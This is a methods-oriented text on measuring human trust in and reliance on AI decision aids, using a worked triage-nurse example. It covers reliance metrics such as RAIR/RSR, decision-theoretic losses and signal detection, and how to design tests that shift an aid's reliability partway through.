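A test should record both trust ratings and reliance, because one may not closely predict the other. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, questionnaire scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with agreement and 0.25 with switching, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Agreement and switching correlated with each other at 0.70, partly because every switch to the AI's answer also counts as an agreement.

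The correlation of 0.25 probably understates the link between trust and reliance, because each person judged only 15 students. If everyone had the same 73% chance of agreeing on every student, luck alone would give the agreement rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 12.5 points. Much of the difference between participants could therefore be noise, which would weaken any correlation.

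Better evidence comes from factors that affected trust and reliance differently. Answering first led people to accept more wrong advice but had no overall effect on the trust they reported. Participants who said they knew the subject reported more trust but didn't follow the AI more often. Schrills and colleagues also found notably low correlations between trust and reliance. Their participants' reliance matched the reliability the experimenters had told them to expect, which suggests that what people know about a system's accuracy may predict their behaviour better than a trust rating does.

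Klingbeil and colleagues published a well-known experiment on over-reliance in 2024, using a design they had described a year earlier in the conference paper *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023). Participants play a game for money in pairs, changing partners every round. The first player either keeps a sum or hands it to the second player. If the first player hands it over, the sum triples, and the second player either keeps everything or returns half. In one round, the first player gets advice that appears to come from an AI or a human expert and draws on the new partner's past decisions. The experimenters compare the player's choice with the player's own stated intuition and with the choices of a control group that gets no advice.

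Schreck and colleagues treat following counterintuitive advice as a sign of overtrust, which is debatable because nobody can know beforehand what the partner will do, and an unsure player may reasonably defer to the AI. The design is good at showing whether people give up their own judgment, but it can't establish whether their trust matches the AI's accuracy.

Voorter's bachelor's thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), reports that Klingbeil and colleagues found people followed ChatGPT's advice more often than human advice, even against their own judgment. Voorter ran a simplified version of their game and found no difference between the two sources. The thesis study had only 71 participants, nearly all of them young students, so it is weak evidence against the original finding.

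Fike and colleagues say the 2024 experiment found that trust fell more than reliance after errors. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 design, in which each player gets advice only once and so has no earlier errors to react to. Unless the design changed before publication, the experiment is weak evidence about how people adjust to a failing system.

Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies and found none that used a formal calibration analysis, like the one for rain forecasts, to compare people's expectations with a system's actual performance. Only two of the six, the experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues and a study by Fahnenstich and colleagues, reported much about reliance as behaviour. In the Fahnenstich study, higher risk affected people's stated trust in the AI more than their reliance on it.

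Six studies are too few to show how common such analyses are in the field. Fike and colleagues searched one database, excluded areas such as education and retail, and describe their review as focused rather than comprehensive. Several of the six studies also didn't expose people to controlled errors, so researchers had little opportunity to measure how people adjusted. Still, the review shows that research on trust can easily omit the comparison that calibration requires.

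### Predicting trust from the body

Physiological sensors could in principle track trust without asking people to rate it. Rindfuss and colleagues recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance (a measure of sweating), eye movements, and electrical activity and blood oxygen in the brain, and built a statistical model to predict the slider ratings from these measurements. On trials not used to build the model, it explained about 64% of the variation in ratings, with a typical error of 13% of the scale.

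But those trials came from the same 12 people, on the same days, as the data used to build the model. When the researchers held out all of a person's data instead, the predictions got worse, because people differ so much. The 64% also doesn't reflect the sensors alone, since the model could use button clicks and questionnaires about personality and background. Qin and colleagues, who used only brain activity, report an average correlation of 0.60 between predicted and actual ratings, again for held-out trials from people whose other trials were used to build the model.

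Sun and colleagues did test their models on people whose data the models had never seen. They recorded gaze, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature while 40 participants read health information from humans or AI. The models could tell high trust from low trust 73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and explained 35% of the variation in trust scores. That is better than chance but not accurate enough for judging an individual nurse, and reading health information is a different task from deciding whether to follow advice.

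All three teams trained their models to predict people's own ratings, so even a perfect model would only reproduce those ratings, which would be no easier to compare with the aid's accuracy. Sensors may be more useful for measuring strain. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*, for example, used brain activity to study mental workload instead of trust.

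### A minimum set of records

For the triage aid, a workable minimum is:

- For every patient, the nurse's first answer (where the design asks for one), the aid's recommendation, the final decision, the correct answer and the patient's age group. The requirement's two limits depend on these, as do the formulas for scoring reliance.
- The time of each decision, and whether the nurse opened the patient's history first. The times separate decisions made before the aid got worse from those made during and after the four hours allowed for adjustment. The checks help explain why a nurse accepted bad advice.
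- Estimates of the aid's accuracy for several groups of patients, and of the nurse's own accuracy, at the start, shortly before the change and four hours after it. These reveal whether the nurse noticed the decline and knew which patients it affected.
- A single trust slider at the same three points. If a nurse estimates the aid's accuracy correctly but barely trusts it, the objection is probably about something else, such as privacy or the hospital's motives, and more information about accuracy is unlikely to change it.
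- A short rating of stress or workload at each break. Without it, the tester can't tell whether nurses coped with the pressure or never felt any.

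## Scoring reliance against the quality of the advice

Testers can combine the nurse's first answer, the aid's recommendation, the final decision and the correct answer into many scores. Some lead to opposite conclusions about the same nurse, as an invented example shows.

A newly qualified nurse sorts 100 patients into "see now" and "can wait", answering once before seeing the triage aid's recommendation and once after. The nurse's first answers are right for 65 patients, and the aid's recommendations are right for 80.

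| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's first answer right | 55 | 10 |
| Nurse's first answer wrong | 25 | 10 |

The nurse and the aid disagree about 35 patients. (There are only two possible answers, so they agree on the 10 patients they both get wrong.) The nurse switches to the aid's answer for 15 of the 25 patients where only the aid is right and for 4 of the 10 where only the nurse is right, and keeps every answer that the aid shares. The nurse therefore makes 55 + 15 + 6 = 76 correct decisions, which is 11 more than the nurse would have made alone and 4 fewer than if the nurse had accepted every recommendation.

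### Eight patterns and three ways to label them

A person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns. Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed, and these views differ in how they classify the patterns.

| First answer, advice, final decision | Patients | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
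|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 10 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | 15 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 4 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
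| Right, wrong, right | 6 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right, right, wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right, right, right | 55 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Ten of the 22 studies take the traditional view, which doesn't use people's first answers and so works even when they see the advice immediately. But when there are only two possible answers, "appropriate reliance" in this sense means the same as a correct final decision, so the nurse scores 76% on both. The traditional view also counts the nurse's errors on 10 patients as over-reliance, even though the nurse would have got those patients wrong without any aid.

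Another ten studies take the appropriateness view, which comes from Schemmer and colleagues and covers only cases where the person's initial answer differs from the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for instance, uses the view's four outcomes to study how people respond to an AI with systematic errors. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the other four patterns, in which the initial answer matches the advice, partly because they reveal little about reliance. They also doubt that "reliance" is the right word when someone abandons an answer that the AI shares. Testers should still count those cases, because a measure limited to disagreements would miss an exhausted nurse who starts changing right answers that the aid has just confirmed.

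The remaining two studies take the dominance view, which Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) developed in *AI Shall Have No Dominion* to measure whether an AI's influence helps or harms. They call harmful influence automation bias and helpful influence algorithm appreciation. The distinction is useful, but the labels are confusing because "over-reliance" means giving up one's own answer for the AI's, whatever the result. The 15 patients for whom the nurse was right to switch therefore count as cases of "beneficial over-reliance".

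### Agreement, switching and over-reliance rates

The nurse's *agreement rate* is 84%, but in 65 of those 84 agreements the nurse's answer already matched the advice before the nurse saw it. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied a lot between the studies, and the clinicians reading MRI scans tended to stick to their first answers.

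The *switch rate* covers only the disagreements. Here it is 19 of 35, or 54%, but it doesn't measure whether switching was correct. A nurse who made all 19 switches where the aid was right would finish with 84 correct decisions. A nurse who switched for all 10 patients where the aid was wrong, and for nine where it was right, would finish with 64.

An *over-reliance rate* does take the quality of the advice into account. The trouble is that researchers divide by different things.

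| What the rate divides by | Calculation | Over-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong recommendations | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Wrong recommendations that contradicted a right first answer | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| All disagreements | 4 of 35 | 11% |

Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance in their text as accepting incorrect advice, which suggests the formula in the top row, but their appendix gives the formula in the bottom row. Two papers could therefore report over-reliance rates of 11% and 70% for the same nurse.

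The triage requirement uses the top row. This nurse rejects 10 of the aid's 80 right recommendations (12.5%), which is within the 15% limit, but accepts 70% of the 20 wrong ones, which is above the 30% limit. Half of the wrong recommendations match the nurse's own unaided mistakes, so the aid's influence does not explain all of that failure. The 70% is the better guide to how many patients the nurse and aid get wrong together, and the 40% to how often the nurse abandons a right answer because of bad advice.

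Pooling right and wrong advice into one score causes a different problem. The score can rise simply because people follow more advice, provided that most of it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Following more advice would raise our nurse's score too, since the aid is right in 25 of the 35 disagreements.

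### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues avoid pooling by using two ratios. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of final answers that were right when the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the same share when the person's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong.

- RAIR = 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60
- RSR = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60

(Anyone copying formulas should take them from Schemmer and colleagues or Campagner and colleagues. The RSR formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis has the same expression above and below the line, so it always equals 1.)

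Neither ratio means much alone, because someone who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and someone who never does has an RSR of 1. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations using examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that highlight features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation, which RAIR alone would not have shown.

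A simple check is to compare RAIR with 1 − RSR, which is how often people switch to *wrong* advice that contradicts them. The two figures will be the same for someone who switches at random. For our nurse they are 60% and 40%, so the nurse has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with half of the AI's advice wrong by design. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed one study in which 244 non-experts made judgments about art and another in which 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology made skin diagnoses. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions about medical images, fake videos, online reviews and other tasks.

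| Task | Switched to right advice (RAIR) | Switched to wrong advice (1 − RSR) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, advice only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 |
| Hotel reviews, advice with explanations | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 |
| Art | 30.6% | 33.4% | −2.8 |
| Dermatology | 10.0% | 14.9% | −4.9 |
| Ten datasets pooled | 34% | 20% | 14 |

Participants in the advice-only group kept their own answer in 72% of cases when the advice was wrong and in 70% when it was right, so they were mostly reluctant to switch. Schemmer and colleagues take the first figure, the RSR, as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, which seems mistaken. The explanations may have helped a little, though the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant. The small negative differences for art and dermatology probably don't mean that people preferred wrong advice, because each participant saw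 only five wrong recommendations, but they don't show that people could spot it either.

RAIR and RSR also don't show how often each kind of disagreement comes up. Our nurse has the same score on both, but rejects right advice 10 times and accepts wrong advice only four times. RSR can also be very noisy, since with 10 eligible patients a single decision moves it by 10 percentage points.

Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to score 1 on both, because people can learn to recognise an AI's systematic errors but not its random ones. If all the errors were random, people would be most accurate if they always followed an AI that was better than them on average and never followed one that was worse. Schemmer and colleagues instead call reliance appropriate when the person with AI advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. Our nurse doesn't meet this standard, scoring 76%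 with the aid when the aid alone scores 80%.

### Accuracy before and after wrong advice

Liu looks at the result instead of the switching. The question is how well people perform on the cases where the AI is wrong, and how much of that is due to the advice. It takes three figures:

- Accuracy before advice on those cases: 10 of 20, or 50%.
- Accuracy after advice on the same cases: 6 of 20, or 30%.
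- The difference: −20 percentage points.

Measuring people's accuracy before they see the advice keeps testers from blaming the AI for errors people would have made anyway. Liu reanalysed a trip-planning study with 258 participants in six conditions. When the advice was wrong, final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across the conditions, but the accuracy of people's first answers had varied in nearly the same way. On average, accuracy fell only from 47.3% to 45.7% after the advice. Judged by final accuracy alone, people appeared much more vulnerable to bad advice on more complex tasks, but the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant once Liu adjusted for first answers.

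The difference between the two figures has a limitation too, because people can't lose more accuracy than they had before the advice. If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, the drop equals their accuracy before advice multiplied by 1 − RSR, or 50% × 0.4 = 20 points for our nurse. A nurse who got only 10% of these patients right beforehand could lose at most 10 points, even by accepting all the aid's advice.

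Liu also calls for reporting how much people gain when the AI is right, because people can look resilient by simply ignoring the AI. Accuracy on wrong-advice cases fell by 17.2 points in the art study and 7.1 in the dermatology study. But the dermatology participants accepted right advice in only 10% of the cases where they needed it, so their smaller drop doesn't show that they used the AI better. In the art study, participants who lost less accuracy to wrong advice tended to do worse on the cases where the AI was right. For our nurse, accuracy on the 80 right-advice patients rises from 69% to 87.5%, a gain of 15 patients against a loss of four.

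Judging one's own performance more accurately doesn't necessarily improve these figures. In a logical-reasoning study that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial made participants better at judging their own performance but had almost no effect on how they coped with wrong advice. Liu also gives measures of loss and recovery over time, for tests in which the AI becomes less reliable and stays that way.

### Judging the decision by what the nurse could have known

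All the measures so far score reliance in hindsight. If a nurse sensibly follows an aid that is usually right and the aid is wrong this time, the case still counts as accepting wrong advice.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it. It adopts Fok and Weld's distinction between *outcome-graded* reliance, judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, and *strategy-graded* reliance, judged by whether the AI or the person was more likely to be right.

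To apply this to the nurse, we need to know what information was available. Suppose the only useful clue in a disagreement is the patient's age, because the aid has become unreliable for patients over 75.

| Disagreements | Aid right | Nurse's first answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 22 patients aged 75 or under | 20 | 2 |
| 13 patients over 75 | 5 | 8 |

The calculation then has five steps.

1. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the nurse follows the aid: 19 of 35, or 54%. (This is the switch rate under another name.)
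2. The *rational baseline* is the better of two blanket policies, always following the aid (80 correct) or always following the nurse's first answer (65). It is 80.
3. The *rational benchmark* is the best expected score for someone who uses the clue. That person follows the aid for the 22 younger patients and is right about 20, then keeps the first answer for the 13 older ones and is right about 8. With the 55 patients on whom both were right, the total is 83. This person's reliance level is 22 of 35, or 63%, and Guo and colleagues call that the appropriate level. Our nurse is below it and therefore under-relies.
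4. The next figure is the best expected score for someone who uses the clue but follows the aid only 19 times, like the nurse. All 19 should be younger patients, and the aid will be right for about 17.3 of them. The first answer will be right for about 0.3 of the other three younger patients and for 8 of the older ones. The total is about 80.5.
5. The nurse's actual score is 76. So the nurse loses about 2.5 points (83 − 80.5) by following the aid too seldom, which is the *reliance loss*. The other 4.5 points (80.5 − 76) go on following it for the wrong patients, which is the *discrimination loss*.

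Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is three points here, giving about 0.8 and 1.5. This makes different tests easier to compare, but the results become very large when the gap is small, so the losses in points are worth reporting too.

Losses are measured in points because a wrong reliance level doesn't always affect performance. If the nurse and the aid were both guessing, any reliance level would produce the same poor results, so correcting it wouldn't help.

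The diagnosis in step 3 is that the nurse should have followed the aid more often in the cases where the nurse had to choose. This may be surprising, because accepting 14 wrong recommendations and rejecting 10 right ones sounds like too much reliance, but 10 of those 14 acceptances were the nurse's own mistakes. The nurse also agrees with the aid 84% of the time although it is right only 80% of the time, which counts as over-reliance under the definition that Schoeffer and colleagues use. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published research. People with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they under-rely on it, but researchers then report that the main problem was accepting its errors.

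Scoring with hindsight also sets a standard that nobody could meet. Perfect RAIR and RSR would give the nurse 90 correct decisions. The ideal user of the age clue gets 83 and scores 0.80 on both ratios, because they follow the aid for two younger patients when it is wrong and overrule it for five older patients when it is right. Even ideal use of the clue would therefore give the nurse only seven of the 14 additional correct decisions needed for perfect scores.

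Outcomes still matter for safety, because a patient wrongly sent to the waiting room faces the same risk even if the nurse's decision was reasonable. The ideal user's final decisions would match 12 of the aid's 20 wrong recommendations, or 60%, which is double the limit in the triage requirement. Training nurses in when to follow the aid would therefore not be enough to meet the requirement. The hospital would need a better aid, a nurse who makes fewer mistakes unaided, or some other way of catching the errors that the nurse and the aid share. The benchmark is useful here because it shows how much people could improve by relying on the aid differently.

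Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations didn't improve people's results on law-school admission questions because the explanations led them to over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on the AI too much, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust it less would probably not have helped much. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, answering before seeing the advice reduced the reliance loss but slightly increased the discrimination loss.

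The remaining experiment, by Lai and Tan, used hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little by overruling it. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together. Testers can check for this problem with a small pilot before recruiting everyone.

### What the benchmark needs

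The hardest part is deciding what the ideal user is supposed to know. The nurse makes the same decisions in every row of this table.

| What the ideal user can see in a disagreement | Benchmark | Best score at the nurse's reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 80 | 73.1 | 6.9 | −2.9 |
| Whether the patient is over 75 | 83 | 80.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
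| Enough to know who is right | 90 | 84 | 6 | 8 |

The top row has a negative discrimination loss because the nurse did better than someone choosing at random. If that wasn't luck, the nurse must have used information that the tester left out.

The bottom row can arise by accident. Real cases are often unique, particularly when they include free text or images. If a tester estimates the best choice for each unique case from the data, the "ideal user" learns the answer to every case. Guo and colleagues treat the resulting estimate as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group, and use held-out data to check that the groups aren't too fine. Their main results use the upper bound, and they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions. In a smaller test, the two bounds may be too far apart to tell which loss is larger.

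The framework needs a lot of data. Guo and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary experiment in which 200 people each judge 20 cases, first alone and then with the AI, producing 4,000 pairs of decisions. A hospital with 15 nurses will have far less data. It could still use one or two clues chosen in advance, such as age group, and repeatedly resample its data to see how much the losses vary.

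Participants also have to give an independent first answer, although the tester could ask for it in a separate session on the same cases. Someone must decide how serious each kind of mistake is. The example treats all mistakes as equal, which is wrong for triage, where leaving an emergency in the waiting room is much worse than seeing a healthy patient too soon.

The framework allows only two choices, the person's answer or the AI's. It doesn't cover a nurse who responds to a disagreement by calling a doctor, or a forecaster who settles on a number between their own and the AI's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also note that the discrimination loss doesn't distinguish between people who misjudge the AI and people who misjudge themselves. The accuracy estimates that nurses give at breaks can help tell these two groups apart.

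A change in reliability also complicates scoring, because the ideal user already knows how often the aid is right for each age group, and no real nurse could know that just after an unannounced change. Comparing nurses with the 83-point benchmark during the first hour would be unfair to them, because they hadn't yet received the information it assumes. It is better to calculate one benchmark for the period before the change and another for the period after the time allowed for adjustment has passed.

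### Signal detection as a lighter alternative

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates similar problems with less data. Berger and colleagues count switching to right advice as a hit and switching to wrong advice as a false alarm. The hit rate is therefore RAIR, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR. Two measures follow, in which z converts a rate into its position on a standard normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1):

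- Discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- Bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A higher d′ means a person is better at telling right advice from wrong, and a d′ of 0 means they can't tell them apart. A negative c means a general tendency to accept advice, and a positive c means a tendency to reject it. Our nurse has a d′ of about 0.5, and the ideal user of the age clue has a d′ of about 1.7. Both have a c of 0. The pooled figures from Berger and colleagues give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and too reluctant to take advice.

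The two measures can point to different remedies. In one of the ten datasets, the AI was right on 87% of hotel reviews and people on 51%, so accepting more advice would have helped a great deal. In another, people were right on 88% of book reviews and the AI on 84%. People's bias there was already close to neutral, so they needed to get better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

For our nurse, signal detection leads to different advice from the framework of Guo and colleagues. Their ideal user follows the aid in 63% of disagreements. But if the nurse's d′ stays at 0.5, the most accurate policy is to follow the aid in about 97% of them, which would give roughly 80.1 correct decisions. The nurse should aim for 63% if the hospital can teach them to watch for patients over 75. Otherwise, the nurse's doubts about the aid are so uninformative that overruling it is hardly ever worthwhile.

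This assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best bias that accounts for the harm from each kind of mistake, and describes over-reliance as a standard for checking AI output that is too lenient for the stakes. When the nurse and the aid disagree, the aid is right 2.5 times as often as the nurse, so the nurse should lean towards the aid unless following wrong advice is more than 2.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. That may well be true when the aid recommends "can wait", and probably isn't when it recommends "see now", so it would be sensible to score the two recommendations separately.

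Signal detection also has weaknesses. The formulas assume that people's impressions of right and wrong advice follow normal curves with the same spread, which is doubtful if they rely on a single yes-or-no clue such as age. A low d′ can mean either that the nurse missed the clues or that there were none to find. And d′ becomes infinite if either rate is 0 or 1, which happens often when a nurse sees only a few wrong recommendations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the count of accepted recommendations and 1 to the number of cases. A nurse who accepts none of four wrong recommendations then has a false-alarm rate of 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10%. With so few cases, the correction has a large effect on the result, so it is better to combine several sessions.

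Testers should publish the counts for all eight patterns, separately for each group of patients and each period of the test, whichever scores they prefer. Anyone can then recalculate the rates with a different denominator, or try another benchmark based on the same groups.

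## Changing the AI's reliability during the test

In daily use, nobody knows exactly when an aid gets worse, so nobody can measure how long its users take to respond. A tester can control the timing by using past patients whose correct answers a panel of doctors has agreed on, and scripting which of the aid's recommendations for them are wrong. From a chosen point, the tester makes the aid wrong more often or for different patients. This planned change is called a *reliability shift*.

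### Kinds of change

| Change in the triage aid | Failure in use that it imitates | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden drop: 90% right, then 60% from the next patient on | A faulty update, or a broken link to laboratory results | How much people lose at first, and how fast they respond |
| Gradual slide: a few points worse each hour | Patients slowly becoming less like those in the aid's training data | Whether people notice a decline that has no obvious start |
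| Recovery: 90%, then 60%, then 90% again | A fault that the vendor later fixes | Whether people return to good advice |
| Errors in one kind of case | A group of patients the aid has rarely seen | Whether people learn where the aid fails as well as how often |
| Isolated wrong answers | The ordinary mistakes of a good system | Whether people catch an error when nothing has put them on guard |

A sudden drop is the easiest to interpret, because the tester knows exactly when to start timing the nurse's response. With a gradual decline, it makes sense to start timing when the aid's accuracy falls below the nurse's own. If the nurse is right on 80% of patients and the aid's accuracy falls from 90% in steps of five percentage points, timing starts at the step to 75%.

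If the AI's reliability drops and then recovers, the tester can compare how often nurses follow it before the drop and after the recovery, when it is equally accurate. If they follow it less after the recovery, the drop has left them too wary. Isolated errors give people no lasting change to adapt to, so the tester can't measure how quickly they adapt. The art and dermatology studies that Liu reanalysed had isolated errors, with five wrong recommendations among 24.

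When there are only two possible answers, the aid's accuracy should stay above 50%. An aid that is right on 20% of patients is as informative as one that is right on 80%, because a nurse who noticed could choose the answer it didn't recommend.

### Warnings and feedback

An announced change imitates a notice from the vendor, such as "accuracy is currently lower for patients over 75". An unannounced change tests whether nurses notice the decline for themselves. Both are worth running, with different nurses. If the warned nurses pass and the others fail, the problem is noticing the decline. If both groups fail, the warned nurses know about the decline but can't act on it, perhaps because they can't tell which recommendations are wrong.

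Changing the AI's reliability without telling participants involves some deception. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) stated in the consent form that the study required some deception, then explained everything afterwards and gave participants the correct answers. They also warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct, which is honest without revealing when or how often it will be wrong.

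Their experiments show that feedback matters a great deal. In one, 123 students answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always disagreed with the student. Students switched to its answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The 61% figure is high partly because students felt unsure about their fifth question. By the fourth conversation, which covered a question they felt confident about, students switched to the always-wrong chatbot's answer in only 35% of disagreements.

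Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who received feedback followed helpful chatbots 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people followed unhelpful chatbots at least as often as helpful ones. Each chatbot's accuracy could change only in the fifth and final conversation, so these figures show whether people can learn how good an adviser is, but not whether they can revise that view later.

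Feedback this prompt and clear is probably unusual. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, that results often arrive late or depend on many other causes, and that some questions never get a definite answer. A test should therefore give people feedback when they would get it at work. If nurses normally learn a doctor's assessment an hour later, a test that shows the correct answer immediately will make them look more adaptable than they are.

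The tester can also ask people what they noticed. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes a study in which people played games with two AI advisers, one for offence and one for defence. After each game, participants said whether either adviser had made a completely wrong suggestion with high confidence. They could also answer that they hadn't paid attention to the confidence levels.

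### A sudden drop in a chess experiment

*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 100 people who knew the rules of chess each solved 30 puzzles with an AI's help. For each puzzle, the player chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned whether it was advantageous. The player then rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves.

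Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* describes a test in which researchers changed the reliability of an AI's chess suggestions without warning the players. For 50 players, the AI made good suggestions 80% of the time in the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time in the last ten. For the other 50, the rates were reversed. A good suggestion was the best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. A bad one was the seventh-best, which the researchers made sure was always disadvantageous.

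The reverse group is a valuable control because both groups would have done worse if the last ten puzzles were harder or everyone was getting tired. In Liu's reanalysis, the ratio between the two groups' changes in the odds of a good final move was 0.096, where 1 would mean no difference.

Liu also checked the players' first moves, which they made before seeing the suggestion. The change in these moves didn't differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.67), so the players hadn't obviously become worse at chess, which suggests that the advice was the cause. But a high p-value doesn't prove that unaided performance stayed level, so testers should report the size of any change and its margin of error.

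This check could also catch a problem with the two-step protocol. People who expect to accept the AI's advice may put less effort into their first answers, which would make their unaided accuracy appear to fall.

If the tester can recruit enough people, a third group whose AI stays at the same accuracy would show how the other two groups would have done without any change, which a reverse group alone can't do.

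### Measuring loss and recovery

In Liu's study, players whose AI got worse made good final moves 69.6% of the time in puzzles 11–20, just before the change. That rate fell to 20.8% in puzzles 21–25 and rose to 32.8% in puzzles 26–30.

Dividing the later figures by the earlier one gives the share of performance that remained:

- Puzzles 21–25: 0.208 ÷ 0.696 = 0.299
- Puzzles 26–30: 0.328 ÷ 0.696 = 0.471

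The *depth of loss* is 1 minus the lowest share, or 1 − 0.299 = 0.701. *Preserved function* is the average of the shares, (0.299 + 0.471) ÷ 2 = 0.385. Preserved function depends on how long the loss lasts as well as how deep it is. Liu counts any share above 1 as 1, so later gains can't cancel earlier losses.

Liu treats the rise of 12 percentage points between the two later periods as partial adaptation. That is plausible, but ten puzzles at 20% accuracy contain only about two correct suggestions. If more of them came in the last five puzzles, performance would have risen even if participants had learned nothing. A tester should put the same number of wrong suggestions in each period.

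Preserved function also depends on which puzzles serve as the baseline. Using all of the first 20 raises it from 0.385 to 0.443, which implies that about 60% of final moves in those puzzles were good.

Preserved function is harder to interpret for individuals. A player whose true accuracy stays at 70% will sometimes get only two or three of five puzzles right by chance, which lowers their score, but getting all five right can't raise it above 1. Such a player would average about 0.88 despite losing no ability. Individual scores therefore need to be compared with those of people whose AI didn't change.

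The bigger problem is that the baseline includes the AI's help. Suppose a nurse is right on 80% of patients alone and 88% with a good aid. If the aid becomes useless and the nurse ignores it, their accuracy returns to 80%. Preserved function is then 0.80 ÷ 0.88 = 0.91, so the nurse appears to have lost 9% of their performance, even though ignoring the aid was the right response.

How much of the chess players' loss was avoidable depends on how well they played alone, which neither Liu nor the data article reports. Anyone can calculate this exactly from the public dataset, which marks every first move as advantageous or disadvantageous. The published figures also allow a rough estimate.

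Let *f* be the share of puzzles in which players took the AI's move, and *u* the share of their own moves that were good. Suppose *f* and *u* were the same before and after the change, and players were no more likely to take good suggestions than bad ones. The later figure is the average over puzzles 21–30:

- Before: 0.8*f* + (1 − *f*)*u* = 0.696
- After: 0.2*f* + (1 − *f*)*u* = 0.268

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.6*f* = 0.428, so *f* is about 71%. Substituting that into either equation gives *u* as about 44%.

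On this estimate, if players had ignored the AI completely after the change, they would have made good moves 44% of the time instead of 27%. That would have avoided about two-fifths of the 43-percentage-point drop. The rest of the drop came from no longer having good advice, and players could not have prevented it by being more vigilant.

If players had some skill at choosing which suggestions to take, or relied on the AI less after it got worse, their own accuracy must have been below 44%, and even less of the loss was avoidable. The opposite would hold if they followed the AI more after it got worse, which could happen if repeated bad results made them doubt themselves.

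A tester should therefore report the avoidable loss separately, by comparing people's first and final answers on the same cases after the change. Liu's protocol allows both an unaided baseline and one that includes the AI's help. The aided baseline shows what the hospital loses when the aid fails, and the unaided one shows how much of that loss the nurses could have prevented.

### A gradual slide in two colour experiments

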